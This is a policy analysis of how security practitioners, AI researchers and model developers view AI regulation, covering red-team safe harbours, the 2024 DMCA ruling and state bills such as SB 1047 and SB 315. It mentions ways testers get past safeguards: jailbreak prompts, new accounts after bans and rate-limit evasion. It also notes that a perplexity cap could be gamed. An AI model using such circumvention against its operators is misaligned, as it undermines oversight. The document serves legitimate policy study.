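None of these surveys put the same question to security professionals, AI researchers and the public. Zhang and colleagues compared researchers with the American public, and O'Donovan and colleagues reused questions from British public surveys. The best comparison on regulation is Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), which also leaves out security professionals as a group. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. It also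 surveyed 1,013 AI experts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the experts were US-based authors or presenters at AI conferences, and they answered between August and October.

BABL AI's *Americans and AI Experts Split on Artificial Intelligence's Future, Pew Study Finds* reports that about six in ten AI experts, and about the same share of the public, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. It also reports that 53% of experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI well.

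In these surveys, support for regulation is about 20 percentage points higher among security professionals than among AI experts, but the figures for the public show why this comparison is unreliable.

| Group and survey | Question | Share wanting more regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Security professionals, ISC2, late 2023 | Is there a need for comprehensive and specific AI regulations? | 82% |
| AI experts, Pew Research Center, late 2024 | Is the bigger worry too little regulation or too much? | About 60% |
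| US public, Pew Research Center, August 2024 | The same | About 60% |
| US public, Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount? | 65% |
| US public, in Stanford HAI's report | Will federal regulation go too far or not far enough? | 41% |

About a third of respondents to the last survey were unsure, which explains much of its lower figure. The American public's support for regulation varies by 24 points between surveys, more than the apparent gap between security professionals and AI experts. Some of that variation may be a real change of opinion over time, but wording clearly affects the answers too. Verasight found that naming Senator Bernie Sanders as the source of a proposal to transfer AI company stock to a public fund reduced support from 69% to 64%.

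Mentioning a trade-off can affect answers even more. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked their full sample to weigh safety against the speed of AI development, 32% leaned towards safety, 29% towards speed, and 38% wanted a balance. In the cybersecurity questions, by contrast, 93% chose some regulatory standard.

The surveys don't show a gap between security professionals and AI researchers in how much regulation they want, once question wording is taken into account. They don't prove that the two groups agree either, because differences in questions, dates and samples could easily hide a real gap of 10 or 15 points.

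They say even less about which type of rule each group prefers. The closest results for each type are often about something else.

| Type of rule | Security professionals | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release approval | 85% of 42 want early oversight of AI hacking abilities, form unspecified | 59% support review before publishing risky research (2019) | 81% would let the government block a system found to pose a risk |
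| Export control | No result | No result | 63% would ban exports of powerful models to adversaries (2024) |
| Published safety plans | No result | No result | 89% would require publication of safety test results |
| Incident reporting | Support for mandatory disclosure in general, no percentage | No result | No result |
| Liability | 56% want penalties for senior managers after serious cyber incidents | Two-thirds would hold creators of AI systems responsible | No result |
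| Legal protection for researchers | No result | No result | No result |

The two groups had different defendants in mind when they supported liability, which weakens what looks like the most promising comparison between them. The security professionals wanted penalties for managers of organisations that suffer serious incidents, many of which would be deployers if AI were involved. The AI researchers wanted to hold the creators of AI systems responsible. Both groups could support "liability" in a poll but disagree over a bill that made one party pay instead of the other.

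## What security practitioners have asked governments for

In their submissions on AI, security organisations most often ask for legal protection for researchers, a topic on which the surveys have no results. They have also asked for guidance on testing and better ways to report flaws. In 2026, practitioners also began to demand access to the strongest models for defence. The clearest case on liability comes from individuals.

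### The Hacking Policy Council's submissions

The Hacking Policy Council lists 41 filings, letters and other pieces of work from March 2023 to October 2026. Judging by their titles, nine concern AI, and seven of those date from December 2023 to October 2024. Another eight concern the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort to govern the market in hacking tools. The council's stated goals include better law for testers and wider use of vulnerability disclosure, but not licences for models, published safety plans or rules on who should pay for harm.

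In February 2024 the Hacking Policy Council advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, on how to test AI. It supported testing as a safeguard against poor security, discrimination and inaccuracy, but wanted organisations to combine it with risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response plans. Mitchell (2024) reported in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role* that the council also stressed the difference between security testing and other kinds.

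If a hiring chatbot leaks applicants' files, the owner's security team knows how to receive a report and fix the leak. But if the chatbot ranks women lower, a report may not reach anyone who can act on it, and the person who found the bias may have less legal protection. In its *RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024), the bug-bounty firm HackerOne asked for separate procedures for such flaws because fixing them takes different skills. It also asked for existing liability protections to cover the people who report them.

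HackerOne also asked NIST for a technical guide to AI testing. It said that in its experience, tests lasting 15 to 60 days worked best for specific safety questions, and the best way to pay testers was a fixed fee plus rewards for results. HackerOne sells such tests and would gain from official guidance that recommended them.

Some practitioners consider the distinction between kinds of flaw less important. At a workshop described by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, one speaker argued that AI is software and that secure development would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. She urged people to fix problems rather than argue about definitions.

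The Commerce Department proposed a stricter measure in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to report on their development work, their cybersecurity and the results of their red teaming, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The Institute for Law & AI contrasted this with voluntary commitments, under which companies decide what to share. Under the proposal, the government would have chosen what to collect, and companies that refused could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

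The council commented on the proposal on 10 October 2024, but its list of work doesn't show whether it was in favour. Security practitioners have often objected to reporting flaws before anyone has fixed them, but a report on what a model can do doesn't have to reveal a specific flaw. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

The council's next AI filing, in March 2025, was on the White House's AI Action Plan. HackerOne, whose chief legal officer advises the council, sent its own comments asking for government incentives to red-team high-risk systems before release and periodically afterwards, a standard process for reporting AI flaws, and safe harbours for people who report them. Incentives are much weaker than pre-release approval, since a developer could decline the test and still release the model.

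MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had gone further than HackerOne. The first recommendation in its *AI Red Teaming* (2024) was to make red teaming mandatory. A mandate might bring HackerOne more customers than an incentive would, so revenue alone doesn't easily explain why it asked only for an incentive. However, developers might meet a mandate with their own staff instead of hiring a company like HackerOne.

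Security bodies also differ in whose problems they emphasise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* summarises how two groups run by the centre responded to draft NIST guidance on AI and cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted the guidance to fit existing frameworks, so that organisations could reduce risk without becoming overburdened. It also wanted more guidance on identifying and controlling AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Hacking Policy Council focused on vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and protection for testers. NIST had already taken some of this advice. HackerOne's *Comments on NIST Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that the draft included red teaming and vulnerability disclosure, which the company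 had recommended in March 2025.

The council's advisory committee has included staff from Google, Microsoft and Intel, so its positions are not independent of developers. This arguably makes its request for a safe harbour more credible, because developers would be giving up the ability to threaten legal action. It is harder to tell why the council has said nothing about licences and liability. Members may not see these as the council's business, or developers may have objected.

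The submissions also don't represent the whole profession. NIST's list of comments from early 2024 includes separate filings from Google, Microsoft and Intel, and from the security vendors CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne. Dozens of individuals filed too, but a security chief at a hospital has little reason to spend a week writing to a standards agency. When NIST later asked about securing AI agents, it received over 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), whereas thousands of professionals answer industry surveys.

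### The legal risks of testing a model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a company's chatbot gives worse medical advice to patients who write in broken English. She sends it hundreds of questions, including some that the company's usage policy forbids. The company can close her account and could sue her for breaking its terms of service.

A security researcher who opens a new account to finish her work may also worry about two federal laws. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting round digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation.

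In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. But HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this policy was written for conventional cybersecurity testing and does not explicitly cover tests for toxic content or other unintended results. A researcher studying an AI model's medical advice therefore has less clear protection than one looking for leaked passwords. The policy restrains only federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue either researcher.

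In April 2024, HackerOne asked the Justice Department to extend its charging policy to protect AI research. A HackerOne press release (2024) praised the department for supporting such protection, but a year later the company was still waiting for the policy to change. It then responded to a White House request for public comment on regulations that were holding AI back, saying that legal uncertainty was deterring testers. A safe harbour suits a deregulatory government better than most AI rules do, because it removes a legal risk without giving developers a new duty to report or seek approval.

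### The proposal for a safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour would stop the company from suspending their accounts. Researchers need both protections because a company can end a project by closing an account, without suing anyone.

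One objection is that someone who wants to misuse a model could claim to be testing it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets a research account, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Letting outsiders choose would also address their complaint that developers' own access programmes favour people with connections. Researchers had a strong impression, for example, that knowing OpenAI employees helped them get into the company's programmes.

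Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers who study milder problems or share results only with friends because they are unsure how a company will react. These accounts come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they are good evidence that some testers hold back but can't show how many do.

The group reviewed seven developers' policies, access programmes and enforcement, and found that none offered comprehensive protection. According to Stanford HAI, some companies paid researchers for finding security flaws, but few strongly encouraged research on safety. Many had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. The terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow researchers to jailbreak the models, even to look for threats to US national security.

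In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. The demand was at first mainly for voluntary promises from companies, but three months later Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They observed that Congress encourages bug bounties and protections for security research but does not yet do the same for AI safety research.

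### The 2024 copyright decision

The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years. Security researchers won one in 2015, and for the 2024 round AI researchers requested another to cover tests for bias and other harmful output. In their joint letter, the Hacking Policy Council and academic researchers listed barriers that testers encounter, such as prompt filters, limits on how fast an account can send requests, and restrictions on what a model's output reveals.

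The panel at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) included HackerOne, the council and Shayne Longpre. It also included representatives of copyright owners and of the organizations that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption. None of the leading model developers was on the panel, although their systems were at issue.

The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused the exemption on 28 October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms rather than from Section 1201. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. A second reason, according to Cohen's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, was that the office did not find enough evidence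 that Section 1201 was deterring tests.

Testers still gained something from the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three techniques that, in the office's view, do not by themselves violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on the rate of requests. A researcher can now cite this view if a company threatens her with a DMCA lawsuit.

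Practitioners disagreed about how much had changed. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told Alger for *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (2024) that good-faith testers could use these techniques without fear of reprisal under the DMCA. Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, thought researchers would still sometimes work in a legal grey area. Both may be right, since Ellis was talking only about the DMCA. The researcher with the medical questions could open a second account without violating Section 1201, but the company could close that one too, and she would still have to consider the CFAA. Breaking encryption for research unrelated to security is probably still illegal.

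If Perlmutter was right about the cause, even a full exemption would not have solved the main problem, because copyright law doesn't stop a company from closing an account.

### What companies promise testers

HackerOne (2026) tried to fill part of the gap in legal protection for AI researchers by releasing a standard promise for companies to adopt in January. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith AI research, which matters because the CFAA prohibits unauthorised access. They also agree not to take legal action, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

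A company's promise covers only systems that it owns or controls. A bank could use it to permit tests of its own chatbot, but probably not of another company's model that the chatbot runs on. HackerOne offers the framework to its customers, so the framework may also bring it business. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, though that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the promise.

When HackerOne released the framework, CyberScoop found that the leading developers kept tighter control over outside testing. Some of the testers OpenAI selected contributed as little as five to ten hours a year, though researchers could also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse.

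Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability. It required testers to do only what was needed to prove the flaw existed, and to notify Anthropic before telling anyone else. The company said it supported their right to publish but wanted to coordinate the timing. These terms are similar to those for ordinary vulnerability disclosure and would suit someone who found leaked passwords, but it is less clear that they would protect someone who showed that a chatbot gave some patients worse advice.

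The council is still asking for legal protection. It advised a new federal task force on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, to protect legitimate security research in its recommendations and to consult the council directly.

### Liability for AI agents

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote *AI and Liability*, a June 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, for the public rather than for an agency. They argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, much as it treats a human employee. A company has to honour a contract that its human agent signs, and they see no reason why this should change when the agent is software. Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised, argued in court that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost.

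Their main argument, like Anderson's argument about cash machines, is about incentives. If a company were liable for its employees' mistakes but not for its AI's, it would have an extra reason to replace the employees with AI, even if the AI made more mistakes.

A German court had just held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders cite tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes. They calculate from Google's five trillion searches a year that it produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure is probably lower. They accept that most errors are harmless and that liability might make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, an outcome they say they are "OK with."

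Google is an easy case for Schneier and Sanders's argument because it both develops and deploys its system, so it can fix the system when it makes mistakes. A company that buys access to someone else's model may only be able to restrict what the chatbot does or change supplier. It could try to recover its losses from the developer, but CyberScoop noted that Anthropic's terms disclaim any warranty of accuracy or security. Liability for deployers could therefore leave the loss with a company that can't repair the model, unless it is a large enough customer to negotiate better terms. Schneier and Sanders could reply that the company chose to let a chatbot make promises.

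Practitioners might well disagree about this rule. A security chief at a company that deploys AI agents may have to show after an incident that the company had them under control, while an independent cryptographer can support the rule without taking on that work.

### Access to models for defence

The signers of the June 2026 open letter complained that the export order had taken the best models away from defenders, but a developer's own safeguards can also stop defenders from using its models for their work. Information Age reported that in July, safeguards on commercial models blocked responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, when they tried to analyse an attack. The responders turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

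One incident isn't enough to establish how often safeguards obstruct defenders, but it shows that lifting an export control would not guarantee them a usable model.

In the same month, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and 48 other technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open-weight models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run these models, said that they "democratise defensive capabilities". Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, did not join.

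Practitioners who agree that defenders need strong models can still want different laws. Developers could relax their safeguards for verified security teams, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, and an independent researcher could lose out to a large vendor with contacts at the developer. Longpre and colleagues suspected this was happening with research access. Open weights can be downloaded without such approval, but attackers can download them too. A security chief with verified access might therefore support a licensing law that kept the most capable open-weight models off the market. Responders in Hugging Face's position could lose their fallback under the same law.

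## What model developers have supported and opposed

Model developers have disagreed about almost every major AI bill since 2024, and some have changed sides within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have the clearest records because both comment often on state legislation. They sell similar products and keep the weights of their strongest models private, so their disagreements are hard to attribute to differences between their businesses.

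### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

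OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, warned that it would put open-source AI at risk.

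In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic urged legislators to amend the bill to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, rather than allow enforcement before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains large models, said that California should probably pass the bill. So did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of whom worked for companies that opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

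SB 53, the safety-plan law that Newsom signed a year later, requires less than SB 1047 would have. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls it a "watered-down successor" and describes liability for catastrophic harm as the most controversial part of SB 1047. SB 53 has no such provision and doesn't require outside audits.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying the bill would write into law what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. In August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they complied with federal or international ones. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical post by nomadsvagabonds, calls this an attempt at regulatory arbitrage, in which a company picks the regulator that asks the least of it.

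Lehane's request could also have had an innocent purpose, since documenting a test for California adds little safety if the developer has already documented it for the European Union. The exemption would have been harmless if the substitute rules were as demanding as California's. A voluntary agreement with a federal agency might not have been as demanding, because a company can leave it.

### New York's RAISE Act

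New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and an early version also required outside audits. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, the group called the bill "an eviction notice" for the state's AI startups. But the bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. Anthropic took no official position at the time, but its co-founder Jack Clark also worried about the effect on smaller companies.

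In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the RAISE Act that was closer to California's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and asked Congress to follow. The bill had already lost its audit requirement, which Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* attributes to industry opposition. The companies' praise for the final law is therefore weak evidence that they would have accepted the original.

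### The Illinois dispute of April 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced in February. Under this bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harms that its model caused if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

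| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model took more than 10^26 operations, or over $100 million of computing, to train | Mainly those with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue of at least $500 million |
| Size of catastrophe | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
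| Safety plan | Publishing one is a condition of the liability shield | Developers must publish one and comply with it |
| Outside audit | None | Every year |
| Lawsuits by victims | No claims for critical harms unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | No change |
| State penalties | No enforcement of the safety plan | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

Under SB 3444, harm also had to meet one of two conditions to count as "critical harm" (PPC Land, 2026). Either someone used the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model did something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The second condition could have covered a model that broke into computers on its own and did $1 billion of damage.

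The threshold could have left a developer less liable for a large disaster than for a slightly smaller one. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test, and its model later commits a crime of this kind without human supervision. If the model seriously injures 99 people, they can still sue the developer for negligence. If it seriously injures 100, SB 3444 blocks their claims, as long as the developer published its two documents before release and wasn't reckless.

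Legal scholars disliked the bill for similar reasons. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when a company's activities are highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said that 90% of people his group had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. However, asking people only about an exemption does not tell them what the public would get in return.

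OpenAI mainly argued for consistency. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified that a patchwork of state requirements could create friction without improving safety much. SB 3444 would have treated a developer as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Lehane had asked California to take a similar approach. The bill would also have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

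AI rules could be made consistent without a liability shield. SB 3261 let the attorney general accept compliance with another state's law or a federal rule if that law or rule was substantially equivalent or more protective. If OpenAI had only wanted to avoid duplication, it could have supported that clause.

Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic was defending existing liability, not asking for more. SB 3261 requires large chatbot providers to plan for the risk that a model causes a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, and to report injuries. It lets the attorney general seek up to $50,000 per violation but gives the child's family no new right to sue. This is narrower than Munis's report that the bill would make developers liable for such harms.

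Cunningham soon said it was "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping liability relief. In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the shield and had merely been silent about it. This is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's central provision and Transformer reports that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI." On 22 May, the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee without a vote. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) lists no votes on Anthropic's bill either.

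### Agreement on SB 315

Both companies then endorsed a third Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires safety plans and yearly outside audits. Transformer says the bill began as SB 3261, although its title comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*. It passed 52–5 and 110–0, according to Capitol News Illinois, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), no state had previously required such audits. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

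Other parts of the industry opposed the bill. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that it was too early for audits because there were no certified auditors or settled safety standards. State Representative Daniel Didech replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. Google and Meta have been members of NetChoice, but a trade association doesn't always speak for every member.

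Legislators made the bill easier for developers to accept. Their amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and protected proprietary information, partly to address Anthropic's concerns. They also delayed the bill by a year and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. Under the final law, the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own published plan, so a company that promises little will find it easier to pass.

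Another problem, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, is that developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to cause them the least trouble. Anderson found the same incentive in the Common Criteria scheme for security products. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a duty that New York had dropped, but in a form that leaves them considerable control.

Their agreement didn't last long. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were backing different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and allowed the attorney general to sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions.

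### Preemption and the Great American AI Act

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government that would give developers relief from state AI laws. Google also asked the federal government to preempt state rules on the most advanced models. That summer, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that the ban was "far too blunt". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

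A year later OpenAI was arguing for what Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress builds on state laws, including the one in Illinois. This is a real change from asking for relief, but Congress could still preempt the Illinois law by copying its audit requirements into a federal law that replaces it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) shows how such a trade might work. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it as a discussion draft in June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo regular audits, with penalties of $1 million per violation. In exchange, it would block, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

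The audits would be stricter than those in Illinois. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would license the auditors and write rules on their conflicts of interest. The auditors would also assess whether a company's safety measures were adequate. But Bullock points out that the draft is unclear about what happens if the measures are inadequate, so a developer might be able to hire an auditor, hand over its records and ignore the auditor's advice.

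It is also unclear which state laws would survive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) says the draft would not override the Illinois bill. Bullock thinks a court would probably read the preemption clause more broadly than supporters hope. In his view, it would displace at least the safety laws of Illinois, California and New York. His reading seems better because those laws concern how developers evaluate models and decide whether to release them, and the draft's definition of "development" includes both.

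NetChoice objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements, which it said could expose trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been easier to satisfy. According to Axios, they proposed similar federal regulation even while they differed on state regulation. In July, House members introduced a stand-alone bill that took provisions on audits and transparency reports from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

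A developer that dislikes state audits could therefore support federal ones because it thinks a federal agency would do the job better, or because it wants to get rid of the state laws and expects weak federal enforcement. A bill that included federal audits without preempting state laws would help distinguish these motives, because only a developer with the first motive should still support it.

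### Voluntary commitments in 2026

Some of the companies' promises in 2026 went further than the laws they supported but were not legally binding. On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check the monitoring again, and have independent board members oversee the whole process.

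The accord covers companies that did not endorse SB 315, and its outside check examines the controls themselves rather than a published plan. But nobody can fine a signatory for ignoring it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms similarly. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so a signatory's response to such a bill would be a good test of its sincerity.

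Employees of AI companies had also rejoined the debate by then, when more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter in July. Their signatures don't commit their employers to a position on any bill, as was already clear from SB 1047.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more radical proposal. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This resembles pre-release approval, but developers would set the limits by agreement instead of a government imposing them through licences.

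OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers its perplexity to 5. Calculating perplexity takes little computation, and a regulator or a rival could in principle check the result on the same passages.

Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In it, co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model better at hacking but not at predicting text, so a developer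 could stay under the limit while its model became more dangerous. Kaplan's objections are to perplexity as the measure, and a developer could share all of them and still want limits.

### Lobbying and election spending

According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose faster, from $720,000 to about $3.1 million. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, although it also lobbies on social media, competition and children's safety. The disclosures list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on, but not which side it took.

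Election spending reveals more about developers' positions, because campaign groups choose whom to support. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

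OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while its president, Greg Brockman, was funding Leading the Future, which was campaigning against the law's sponsor. Brockman donated personally, and in May 2026 OpenAI issued statements distancing itself from the group. Even so, a state legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill would have had reason to give more weight to the campaign than to OpenAI's statements.

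A *New York Times* analysis reported by Transformer in May found that Andreessen Horowitz had contributed $115.5 million to the 2026 midterm elections, more than any other donor. Not all of that was about AI, since the firm also funds cryptocurrency campaigns. The *Times* also reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

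Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This was more than six times what Anthropic had spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025, but only about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised that year. Public First Action later gave $500,000 to a super PAC opposing Saikat Chakrabarti, who was running for Congress against Scott Wiener. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53.

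Anthropic's donations match its public positions more closely than Brockman's donations match OpenAI's positions. The donations don't show why Anthropic holds its positions, since strict rules might also bring customers to a company with a reputation for safety.

### Rules that developers already meet

Critics often say that model developers support rules they already meet and oppose liability and outside approval. The best evidence for the first claim is SB 53, which Anthropic itself said would formalise existing practice. Compliance can also take little effort. Bullock notes that xAI, whose founder often warns about superintelligence, met the California requirements with a bare-bones safety framework. OpenAI's support for a 2026 California bill on children and companion chatbots also fits the criticism, since OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter that the bill built on measures it had long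 advanced through its own products.

SB 315 is harder to explain this way. Yearly audits will cost developers money and give outsiders access to their records, and the trade associations opposed the bill over that burden. The Massachusetts tests that Anthropic supported would have been even more demanding. OpenAI preferred a version without those tests, so the criticism describes OpenAI better than Anthropic.

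The two companies' positions on liability in April 2026 don't fit well with the theory that a company's view depends on who pays for failures. Both could have faced enormous claims after a catastrophe, and both would have benefited from the liability shield. Only OpenAI supported it, and it changed its mind within about a month, though the amount it stood to lose hadn't changed. Public criticism is a more likely cause of the reversal. Transformer suggests that OpenAI may also have come to better appreciate the stakes.

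Anthropic risked little by opposing the liability shield, since the bill was unlikely to pass. Its 2024 letter on SB 1047 is stronger evidence that it can accept liability, because that bill reached the governor. In the letter, though, Anthropic offered to accept liability for disasters in exchange for less state enforcement beforehand. None of the Illinois bills it supported would have increased its liability to victims.

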